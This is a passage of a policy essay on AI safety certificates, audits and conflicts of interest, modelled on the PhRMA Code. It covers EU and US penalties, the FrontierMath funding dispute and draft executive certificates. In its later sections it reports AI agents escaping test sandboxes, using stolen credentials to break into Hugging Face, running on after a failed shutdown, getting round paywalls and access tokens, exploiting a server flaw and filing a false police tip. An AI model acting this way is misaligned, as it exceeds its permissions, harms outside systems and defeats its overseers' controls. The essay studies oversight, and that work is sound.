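Securities law also protects shareholders, not the public. If a developer concealed a dangerous test result and its share price never fell, investors would have little basis to sue. At a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, one skipped test might not count as material.

### Europe's larger fines

The European Union's AI Act has the largest penalties of any law now in force for frontier developers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the rules or for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. Negligence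 is enough for a fine, so a company would have little defense if its executive didn't check the information.

The Act comes with a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, developers write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models.

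A developer that signs can more easily show that it complies with the Act, and the Commission can take its commitments into account when setting a fine, but signing doesn't give it immunity. In 2003, the OIG offered drug companies much the same terms for following the PhRMA Code. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt Meta from the underlying rules, just as it doesn't exempt drug companies in Massachusetts.

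European law is probably the closest thing AI has to the legal support behind the PhRMA Code. The European code doesn't appear to include a yearly certificate from a chief executive, but the European Commission could ask a developer whether a certificate it had published was true, and fine it for a misleading answer.

| Law | How it would treat a false certificate | Who might discover the falsehood | Maximum penalty |
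|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Bans it | Employees or the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Bans it from 2027 | A new state office | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Bans it | Yearly outside auditor from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| FRONTIER Act (pending) | Bans knowing falsehoods in transparency reports only | Yearly auditor, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers | $1 million per violation per day |
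| FTC Act | Bans it if it would mislead customers | FTC investigators | Usually none for a first offense |
| US securities law | Lets investors sue if it was material | Shareholders and the SEC | Depends on investors' losses |
| EU AI Act | Penalizes misleading answers to the Commission | The Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

### Trading a certificate for protection from lawsuits

A government could reward good certificates instead of punishing bad ones. Some proposals would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they meet a standard. An early version of California's SB 813, from 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers a defense against some claims for injury or property damage. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from certain lawsuits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers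 use their products, if the developers publish documents explaining how the models work and where they fail.

The case for this is that companies would have a strong reason to join. Nobody knows how courts will treat injuries caused by AI, and a developer might accept demanding tests to remove that uncertainty. A private certifier could also update its tests every few months, which a legislature can't.

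The main objection is that protection like this rewards paperwork. Suppose a certified developer skips a test, and criminals then use the model to do $400 million of damage to a hospital network. If certification is a complete defense, the hospitals recover nothing from the developer, even if the skipped test would have revealed the problem. The developer also has less reason to run tests that the certifier doesn't require. And if developers choose and pay their certifiers, some will hire lenient ones.

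This objection seems decisive against giving a company legal protection for a certificate like PhRMA's, which it could get by writing a policy and training its staff. The objection is weaker when an independent tester has examined the model and the company would lose its protection by hiding problems.

SB 1047 was more cautious. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could have considered the quality of its safety protocol, how faithfully it had followed the protocol, and how the protocol compared with those of similar developers. These factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a good record would have helped the developer in court, but the hospitals could still have argued about the skipped test.

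### How far can competitors police each other?

US antitrust law limits how AI companies can write a strict code and punish those who break it. The law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are not always a defense. In the 1970s, a society of professional engineers defended its ethics rule against competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to careless work and unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that the society could not defend the rule by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

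AI developers might want to make a similar argument. Suppose six of them agreed not to release any new model until all six had finished a common set of safety tests. The agreement might well make the models safer, but it would also delay products and protect slower companies from faster ones. An agreement to stop selling computing power to a developer that refused to sign would be legally riskier, because courts have long been suspicious of boycotts by competitors.

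A code like PhRMA's carries much less antitrust risk because each company decides for itself whether to sign, and PhRMA tells companies to set their caps on speaking fees independently. An association can also publish a list of signatories, hire an auditor or discipline members under fair procedures, particularly if a company can still compete after losing its membership. So antitrust law doesn't justify leaving sanctions out of a code entirely.

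Governments can make cooperation easier. The March version of SB 1047 would have had a state agency set up confidential forums where developers could share ways of managing risk without breaking antitrust law. Companies can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a planned agreement. Congress could go further and authorize an industry body under a regulator's supervision, as it did for securities brokers. Without something like this, the companies that signed the Joint Commitment can discuss safety standards fairly freely but should be careful about enforcing them against each other.

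### Could federal contracts do what Medicare does?

AI developers face no equivalent of exclusion from Medicare, because no government program pays for most people's use of AI. The nearest substitute is federal procurement, since agencies buy AI models and can refuse to buy from a company that breaks its promises.

A federal agency could make a yearly safety certificate a condition of a contract. The False Claims Act covers federal contractors as well as drug companies, so a developer that knowingly submitted a false certificate to get paid could owe triple damages, and an employee who exposed it could collect a share. The government has already used the Act this way for cybersecurity. In 2024 Pennsylvania State University agreed to pay $1.25 million over allegations that it failed to meet security requirements in contracts with the Defense Department and NASA. A former chief information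 officer at one of its laboratories brought the case and received $250,000.

This would fill an important gap. California protects employees who report violations of SB 53 if their job involves managing the risk of serious incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally, but the state doesn't pay them for reporting. Even if it gave a whistleblower 30% of the maximum penalty, that would be only $300,000, which may not persuade a well-paid engineer to risk a career. The SEC pays for tips that lead to sanctions above $1 million, but only for violations of securities law.

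The money involved in federal contracts may be too small, though. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1. Triple damages on $1 are $3, although the Act's separate penalties for each false claim would still apply. The Defense Department's contracts that year were larger, worth up to $200 million each for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, even the full $200 million in a single year would be 2% of sales, a loss that would hurt but that the company would survive.

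The government can also bar a contractor from all federal work, usually for up to three years. That would hurt a developer's federal sales and its reputation with banks, hospitals and foreign governments. But agencies that depend on a model will hesitate to ban its maker, just as the OIG hesitates to exclude a company whose drugs patients need. Courts also ask whether a broken requirement mattered to the government's decision to pay. If an agency kept paying a developer that it knew had skipped its safety tests, a whistleblower's case would be much harder to win.

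The FRONTIER Act would create something closer to exclusion. The commerce secretary could suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. A suspension would threaten all of the developer's income from the model, not only its federal sales. But the secretary could use this power only in an emergency, so it would do little about a chief executive who signed a careless certificate when there was no emergency.

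Procurement wouldn't create a public database like Open Payments, where anyone can look up what a particular drug company paid a particular doctor. The closest AI equivalent is the reporting of serious safety incidents, which California already requires and New York and Illinois will require from 2027. California and New York exempt the individual reports from their public records laws and will publish only anonymized totals. Some of this secrecy is justified, because criminals could learn from a detailed report how to misuse a model. But readers of California's first totals, due from January 2027, won't be able to tell which developer had the incidents or whether its executives had described its safety record honestly.

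## What would a gift ban and training rules cover at an AI company?

The PhRMA Code's gift rules protect doctors' judgment, because patients depend on it and drug companies have reason to influence it. No single profession plays that role in AI, but several groups make judgments about models that other people rely on. Outside evaluators test models for dangerous abilities, and benchmark makers write the tests that developers quote when they announce a new model. Academics publish studies, officials write rules, and someone at each school, hospital or agency chooses a product for everyone else there. Developers can reward all of these people, though rarely with small gifts such as mugs.

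### Evaluators and free access

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it accepts "significant free tokens" from the companies, which measure and charge for model use in tokens. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that several developers give it free access for research even when it isn't running a particular evaluation.

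A flat ban on free access would do more harm than good. If a thorough test used $200,000 worth of tokens, a nonprofit funded by donations would have to pay that money to the company it was examining or run a smaller test. Some kinds of access also aren't normally for sale. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave outside testers of GPT-5 early versions of the model and versions with fewer safeguards. The company also let some of them read the model's written reasoning, where they could look for signs that the model was hiding its abilities.

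The Code's rule on educational items fits free tokens better than its ban on entertainment does. Tokens that an evaluator can spend only on an agreed test are like the plastic model of a knee that the Code lets a doctor accept. METR also uses its free tokens for engineering and general research, which makes them more like the laptop that the Code forbids. Banning those uses would probably be too strict, since much of METR's research becomes public. But METR could publish a dollar value for the tokens each company gives it, so that readers can judge how significant they are.

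Evaluators disagree about whether to take money from developers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, asks developers to pay fair market value. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) bars Apollo from accepting any fee that depends on the outcome and any grant or investment outside the contract. It also excludes staff with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors payment or credits, says that neither ever depends on the results, and reports that some assessors decline.

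Apollo's policy is close to the Code's rules for consultants, and its ban on side grants closes an obvious loophole. But a fair price limits only the size of the reward. An evaluator that gets 60% of its income from one developer, even at fair rates, will find it hard to publish something that might lose it the client. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) therefore call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also call for mandatory disclosure of financial ties and cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

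In such a small field, long cooling-off periods could exclude some of the people who best know where to look, such as a researcher who left OpenAI and couldn't evaluate its models for two years. Disclosing the old job for two years, as the Code requires of doctors on guideline panels, would add only a line to each report. Future jobs are a harder problem, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient and no payment to disclose. Evaluators could at least be required to report when they are discussing a job with a developer and to leave the project until those discussions end.

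### Who needs whom

A drug representative depends on doctors, who can refuse to meet, whereas an AI evaluator depends on the developer for permission to study an unreleased model. The possibility of losing that access may therefore influence an evaluator more than any gift does.

METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design. For example, METR offered participants a "silent exit option", presumably a way to drop out without any public announcement. It showed them a draft a week before publication to give them notice, but did not seek their approval.

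OpenAI keeps more control over what its outside testers publish. The contract excerpts it has released require testers to submit publications for written approval. OpenAI has let METR, Apollo and others publish reports. It says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit its review to those grounds. One excerpt also makes the contract's terms confidential, so a tester who signed it might need OpenAI's permission to tell readers how much OpenAI had paid.

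An AI code could fix this without giving away trade secrets. It could let every evaluator disclose its fees, credits and access, and let the developer remove confidential details but not conclusions. It could also forbid developers from withdrawing access because they dislike a result. Disclosure might have to wait until the model's release, since even the existence of a test can be sensitive. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

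### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

The dispute over FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when nobody discloses a tie in time. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced this mathematics benchmark in November 2024. Its new, unpublished problems would typically take a specialist hours to solve, and the leading models scored below 2%. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored just over 25%.

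On the same day, Epoch updated its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions hadn't mentioned OpenAI. In January 2025 a contractor for Epoch pointed this out in a forum post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, and wrote that many of the mathematicians who contributed problems hadn't known about the funding. They had signed nondisclosure agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email, in case the answers leaked.

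Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirmed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could already see the problems and all the solutions except those to a set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch was still finalizing that set. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed OpenAI's score was legitimate but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test.

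OpenAI had agreed only verbally not to train its models on the problems. Several people replying to the post urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, though one of the contributing mathematicians doubted that anyone could check whether OpenAI had kept it. Others pointed out that a developer can benefit from a benchmark without training on it, by testing many small experimental models and keeping the changes that raise the score. This lets it improve faster than a competitor that sees only its final result.

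Epoch and OpenAI had several chances to disclose all this earlier. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company publicly. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch wrote that the contract had barred it from revealing the funder or the data access, and that it should have "negotiated harder". Epoch later said the contract did allow it to tell contributors that some AI company was paying. It had told only some of them. Even in December, Epoch disclosed OpenAI's support but not that OpenAI had access to the answers.

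Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal", and the economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, wrote of the benchmark's "collapse". Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that o3 did worse in Epoch's own test, published in April 2025, than OpenAI had originally stated. Epoch's figure was about 10%.

The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. OpenAI may have tested a different version of the model, with more computing power and on a different selection of problems. A model that had memorized the answers would probably have done well on Epoch's test too. But OpenAI had the answers and had kept quiet about it, so people had good reason to be suspicious, and they would have been just as suspicious of an honest score.

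### Would the Code have stopped it?

The Code's consulting rules would probably have allowed the deal. OpenAI had a genuine need for hard problems, Epoch had the expertise to get them written, and the two had a contract. Nothing suggests the price was unfair. A ban on developers paying for benchmarks would have prevented the conflict of interest, but the benchmark might then never have been made, since Epoch says it approached several possible funders before partnering with OpenAI.

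The deal fails only the disclosure test, but it fails badly, because the Code has drug companies require disclosure and OpenAI's contract restricted it. If Epoch had disclosed the funding and the access at the start, the mathematicians could have decided whether to take part, and readers could have treated the 25% score with caution.

Epoch AI has since become much more open. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now carries a notice that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch gave similar information to mathematicians at a later problem-writing event. According to its *Epoch impact report 2025*, OpenAI also commissioned the harder Tier 4, but Epoch kept 20 of the tier's 50 problems private.

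Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and commits Epoch to disclosing any industry sponsorship or access to data. It gives dollar amounts for most large donations but not for the companies' contracts, and it may leave out contracts below $30,000. Epoch also invests some of its money in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it can gain when the industry does well.

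OpenAI's money may also have made FrontierMath more accurate for every developer. Epoch's list includes a FrontierMath data audit for OpenAI in 2026, and in June of that year Epoch addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The audit may have helped to find those errors.

Equal access may be the best rule for benchmark makers. Under the terms on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for unsolved problems, companies can pay to use the programs that check answers, but no company can buy exclusive access. This lets developers help fund the benchmark without gaining a private advantage over their competitors.

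### Academics, officials and buyers

Academics often need the same help as evaluators. OpenAI has offered researchers up to $1,000 in credits to study its models, which could pay for a small experiment but is unlikely to win anyone's loyalty. Some rules already cover larger financial ties. US scientists with federal health research funding must tell their universities about relevant outside financial interests above $5,000, and major AI conferences ask authors to disclose funding and competing interests. One OpenAI contract excerpt lets researchers publish findings about publicly available models freely but requires written approval for findings about unreleased ones, which makes unreleased models harder to criticize.

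AI developers could copy PhRMA's sensible rule on student travel almost word for word. A drug company may pay for medical students to attend major conferences, but the university must choose the students. If a developer funded trips to AI conferences in the same way, no student would owe the trip to a recruiter.

Federal officials already face stricter gift rules than the Code sets for doctors. An employee of the US executive branch generally can't accept gifts worth more than $20 at a time, or $50 a year, from a company with business before their agency. A developer usually couldn't give an official the $100 textbook that a drug company may give a doctor. Officials who are discussing a job with a developer must stay out of matters that affect its finances. They can usually take the job after leaving government, but the law restricts how they can lobby their former colleagues. Developers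 could go further and promise not to discuss jobs with any official who is testing their models.

Gift rules make less sense for the access that developers give to government testers, because the access goes to an institute rather than to an official personally. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes partnerships with CAISI and AISI, the American and British government institutes that test AI models, and credits the partnerships with concrete improvements to OpenAI's systems.

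Regulators also rely on outside advisers, who may have ties to AI developers. The European AI Office pays METR to advise on assessing the risk that humans lose control of AI, while developers give METR free tokens. Epoch has worked for both the AI Office and OpenAI. The Code's two-year disclosure rule would also work well for such advisers. METR and Epoch already publish their ties, so the rule would mainly affect advisers who don't.

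AI companies give buyers free trials and discounts, such as the $1 deals that OpenAI and Anthropic offered federal agencies in 2025. These are a little like free drug samples, which the Code allows. A trial helps the buyer find out whether the product works, though it also gets the staff used to it. Personal gifts to the people who choose the product are a separate issue. Schools and hospitals that spend federal grants must already forbid staff who handle contracts from taking favors from suppliers, with an exception for small gifts. When they spend their own money, the rules depend more on state law and their own policies. A flat ban on trips, tickets and personal gifts for the people who choose products would do no obvious harm.

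Training for buyers needs more care. In July 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an AI academy run by the American Federation of Teachers, a union. Teachers can use the training, but they may also influence which chatbot their school buys. The PhRMA Code addresses a similar problem with drug company grants for doctors' continuing education. It says the company should give the money to the organizer, keep its sales department out of the funding decision, and offer no advice on the content or instructors, even if the organizer asks. Under similar rules, an AI developer could pay for a course but couldn't write the lesson that compares its chatbot with a competitor's.

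The Code could apply almost unchanged to doctors who advise AI companies. OpenAI, for example, takes advice from a Global Physician Network and an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. If the company pays a member of either group who also sits on a hospital committee that chooses AI tools, the hospital should know about the payment.

### Who at the company needs training?

An AI developer's sales staff are the closest equivalent to drug representatives, and they should know enough not to oversell a model to a hospital. But people who rarely meet customers make most of the decisions under a safety framework.

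Developers seem to publish little about how they train these people. The European code of practice treats yearly reminders to staff about a company's whistleblower policy as a sign of a healthy safety culture. Those reminders are useful but narrow. In a post about outside cybersecurity tests, OpenAI said it would review how it identifies risky evaluations, handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards, isolates tests, manages credentials, and decides when to stop. OpenAI planned the review to improve its procedures, but the same list would make a decent course for researchers.

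The table suggests what a code could ask for, including checks like the PhRMA Code's periodic assessments.

| Staff | Decision they make | What they should learn | How the company could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Whether an experiment may use the internet or weakened safeguards | How to isolate a test, protect credentials and stop in time | Submit flawed plans among the real ones and count how many pass review |
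| Release managers | Whether test results justify a launch | The framework's limits, and what each test can miss | Give them the file on an old release with a known gap |
| Security staff | Who can reach the model weights | How insiders and hackers steal them | Hire outsiders to attempt a theft |
| Sales staff | What to promise a customer | The model's known weaknesses | Have testers pose as customers |

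The first check would let the company estimate how often reviewers miss flaws, which a quiz can't do. If reviewers approve 3 of 20 deliberately flawed plans, they miss roughly 15% of such flaws, though a sample of 20 is small. The check would waste some time and probably irritate some researchers, but that seems justified after OpenAI revealed in July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a test and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

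Staff also need to know what they may tell an outside evaluator. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with safety concerns, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). Korbak reported being fired over the manner of communicating with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

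The public facts don't show who is right. But the three researchers feared that the company's handling of the dismissals would discourage others from speaking openly, and an employee might plausibly now tell an evaluator less. A developer could reduce this risk with a written list of what staff may share without asking, what needs approval, and who must answer requests within, say, two days. It could train staff on the list, and an outsider could compare any later dismissal with it. The Code leaves discipline entirely to the company. That is more dangerous at an AI company, because an evaluator that takes no money can still reach the wrong conclusion if employees are afraid to talk to it.

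These rules would protect the independence of outside judgment, but they would not by themselves make a model safe. Suppose a developer follows all of them, and an evaluator with no financial ties to it reports that its model can help an amateur build a biological weapon. The public could trust the report more, but the model would be just as dangerous, and the developer could still release it.

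## What would an AI certificate say, and would it have caught recent failures?

Drug executives certify only that their companies have procedures, while executives who sign under Sarbanes-Oxley also vouch for results. An AI code could copy either approach. The two illustrative drafts below are for Example AI, an invented developer that has published a safety framework.

### Two draft certificates

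The certificate of procedures follows the PhRMA Code's wording as closely as possible.

> **Illustration: certificate of procedures**
>
> Example AI has policies and procedures in place to foster compliance with its safety framework.
>
> Signed by the chief executive and the head of safety, January 29, 2027

The certificate of conduct covers what the company did and leaves room for failures.

> **Illustration: certificate of conduct**
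>
> In 2026 Example AI followed its safety framework for every model it trained or used, including models it never released, except as listed here. For each model we applied the version of the framework in force at the time.
>
> Exception 1: On May 6 our staff began using a new model four days before we finished the biological weapons test that the framework requires. The model stayed below the framework's limit.
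>
> Exception 2: From June 2 to June 20 we failed to monitor 3 of our 41 training runs. We have since reviewed the records of two. We no longer have the records of the third.
>
> We relied on reports from all 14 team leaders, our internal auditors, and an outside auditor who examined 9 of our 23 models.
>
> Signed by the chief executive and the head of safety, January 29, 2027

An engineer who knows about a fourth unmonitored run could prove the certificate of conduct false. The certificate of procedures would be true even if Example AI had monitored none of the 41 runs, as long as it had a monitoring policy and had trained people to follow it.

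The missing records would probably make headlines, so Example AI might refuse to sign the certificate of conduct unless its competitors had to sign one too.

### What the signers would need to see

The head of safety could gather the evidence for the certificate of procedures in an afternoon. That evidence would be the framework, the names of the people responsible for each part, and some training records. An outsider could confirm it within a week or so.

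The certificate of conduct has to start with a complete list of models. Computing records are a better source than people's memories, because they show the thousands of chips used even by a failed experiment that everyone has forgotten. Each team leader then reports which tests the framework required, when the team finished them, and where it departed from the rules.

Internal auditors who are not on the research teams compare some of these reports with the test logs. The outside auditor chooses which models to examine, checks the list against the computing records and interviews staff. The executives then read the exceptions, ask about anything that looks odd, and sign.

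Keeping good records of what AI agents do takes a lot of computing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring system at roughly 20% of the computing it monitors. A developer could sign the certificate of procedures without devoting any computing to monitoring.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a police site about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Claude indicated on the site's form that it might have information about a killing.

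Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases. Claude worked around restrictions to reach data that a site had put behind a fee or an access token, and it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency, briefed the White House and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

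An honest executive could have signed the certificate of procedures throughout. Anthropic publishes a report on each model it releases and a risk report every three to six months. In August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a new tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a human.

The executive could probably also have signed the certificate of conduct without listing the false tip. Safety frameworks deal with severe risks, and a single false tip is a nuisance to detectives, so it probably didn't breach any framework. The draft therefore needs another sentence, such as "We also list every case we know of in which one of our models acted on someone else's system without permission."

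Even with that sentence, a yearly certificate would not have revealed the tip sooner. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days after the event but months before a January signature. A quarterly certificate due on September 30 might have revealed it a week earlier, if someone at Anthropic had found the tip by then.

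### The run that kept going

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on September 20 and resumed on October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. It stopped because an AI agent that was supposed to have no internet access had found a way to send queries to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since it announced stronger safeguards on August 18. OpenAI acknowledged "a gap in our controls over network restrictions".

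Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* also reports the failed shutdown. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. If that procedure applied here, the run should have stopped about two hours earlier.

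This is the AI equivalent of the 40 bad lunches. OpenAI had a monitoring system, an automatic shutdown and a rule for staff, so its chief executive could honestly have signed a certificate of procedures on both September 19 and September 21.

The certificate of conduct does better only if the framework covers models in training. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models the company has deployed externally, and "in some cases" internally. An executive could reasonably argue that an agent still in training fell outside the framework, and leave the escape off the list of exceptions. With the added sentence about other people's systems, the executive would have to list the escape.

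OpenAI published its report on September 25, five days after the escape, and a yearly certificate could not provide information that quickly. But preparing to sign one might have exposed the faulty shutdown earlier, because a careful executive would have asked when anyone last tested it. OpenAI now says it can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An auditor could check that claim by timing a shutdown, but could not check a promise to "foster compliance" that way.

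A signature might have helped more with a related allegation. Kahn reports that Transluce, an independent AI research firm, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20. OpenAI had not replied to requests for comment. A company can ignore a journalist's email with few consequences, but an executive signing the revised certificate would have to investigate the claim and decide whether to list the attack. If the attack had happened, leaving it out could expose the company to California's penalties for false statements.

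### Gaps in monitoring, and three dismissals

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that three weeks of testing with deep access revealed weaknesses in how OpenAI had monitored its own AI agents up to July 21. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim, according to *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (Reuters, 2026).

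OpenAI's executives could have signed the certificate of procedures in July, since the company plainly had a monitoring system. Whether they could have signed the certificate of conduct depends on how much monitoring the framework promised. In August OpenAI disclosed that it had not monitored every training run and every other use of a model with tools.

Signing a certificate would have been more likely to help here than in the other three events. Anyone preparing a certificate of conduct would have to ask what share of the agents' work the company monitors, and an engineer could have answered that months earlier. Outsiders would probably still have had to find the subtler weaknesses, because team leaders can't report a flaw they don't know about.

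The dismissal of three OpenAI safety researchers in October is harder to judge. OpenAI says the reason was a breach of trust, while Balesni, one of the three, believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. Chan reports that their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

If OpenAI's framework had promised that nobody would lose a job for raising a safety concern, an executive who believed the company's account could honestly certify that OpenAI had kept the promise. The three researchers would call that certificate false, and signing it wouldn't settle the dispute over why they were dismissed. The certificate could list the dismissals as disputed and name whoever reviewed them, but the public already knew about them from the press and the researchers' own letter.

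The dismissals could also weaken the evidence behind future certificates. If staff become more guarded, team leaders will report fewer exceptions, and the executives who sign the certificates may never learn the reason for the drop.

### Can a company rewrite the rules before it signs?

A developer writes its own framework, so it could discover in November that it had skipped a test, delete the test from the framework in December, and certify full compliance in January. Nothing suggests that any developer has done this, but companies should be able to change rules that no longer fit their models. OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that most of the document dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it discussed were still theoretical.

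The best reply is to judge each action by the version of the company's rules in force on that day, as the draft certificate does. A company then couldn't excuse a test it skipped in November by rewriting the rules in December. It could still skip that test on its next model, so the certificate should also list every requirement the company dropped or weakened during the year, and the outside auditor should comment on the list. The company could still lower its standards, but it would have to disclose the change in a document that its chief executive signs.

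Another objection is that nobody has settled what adequate safety means for a frontier model. Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, can continue. But OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration, and acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI is difficult because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

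Executives can avoid much of this problem by certifying that the company ran the tests it promised and reporting the results, rather than certifying that a model is safe. Readers who find the limits too lax can then object. The PhRMA Code's rule on modest meals has the same gap.

That reply is weaker when someone has to decide which incidents are serious enough to list. Anthropic's assessment of its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests called the behavior misaligned but "within a narrow scope", and added that Claude never tried to conceal evidence. The company later rated the actions on government and other websites as significantly less severe. Both judgments may be right, but Anthropic was judging its own models. Like the PhRMA Code's ban on golf, a fixed trigger leaves less to argue about. One such trigger would be any unauthorized action on someone else's system.

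### Signing for 481 million transcripts

No executive can read everything a company's models did in a year. Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that even a large effort can easily miss something.

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what a model did during a task. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across this set in August while assembling material to share with METR, and found in it a fourth incident, from January.

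Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found no other case as severe.

If Anthropic's chief executive had certified on July 31 that there were three incidents, the statement would have been honest but wrong, because there were four. Even an auditor who drew a million of the 481 million transcripts at random would have had less than a 1% chance of seeing any of them, assuming that each incident filled one transcript. Sampling works for improper lunches because there are dozens of them, but it is nearly useless for an event that happens four times in a year.

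Executives could instead certify how the company searched and what it found. Anthropic's report comes close to this, since it describes both searches and what the first one missed. A chief executive can honestly sign a statement like that without reading the transcripts.

Readers would still have to trust the search, and in this case Claude was reviewing other Claude models. An outside auditor could test the reviewer by planting, say, 20 staged break-ins among the transcripts. If the review caught 19, readers would have some reason to believe it had found most of the real ones.

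### What could an outside auditor vouch for?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit gives. At higher levels, the auditor assumes less, relies less on what the company provides, and examines the whole company rather than mainly a particular system.

AAL-1 represents the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI generally. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. This level requires more access to confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at company-level risks. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

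An AAL-1 audit could support a statement about one model, for instance that Example AI ran the biological weapons test and got the result it reported. The certificate of conduct covers every model, including those only staff use, so it would need something like AAL-2.

Even that wouldn't fully support the words "except as listed". To confirm that a company has hidden nothing important, an auditor has to rule out significant deception, which is possible only at AAL-4. For now, an auditor could honestly report that it found no unlisted exceptions and say where it looked.

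The levels would also make the audits promised in the Joint Commitment easier to judge. If each company named the level it had paid for, customers could tell a thorough audit from a quick one.

The consequences of a bad audit depend on who runs the compliance system. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, examines seven American compliance systems in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It then outlines three such systems for AI and a fourth option that relies mainly on self-regulation.

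| RAND's option | Who checks | Strongest response to a failure | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
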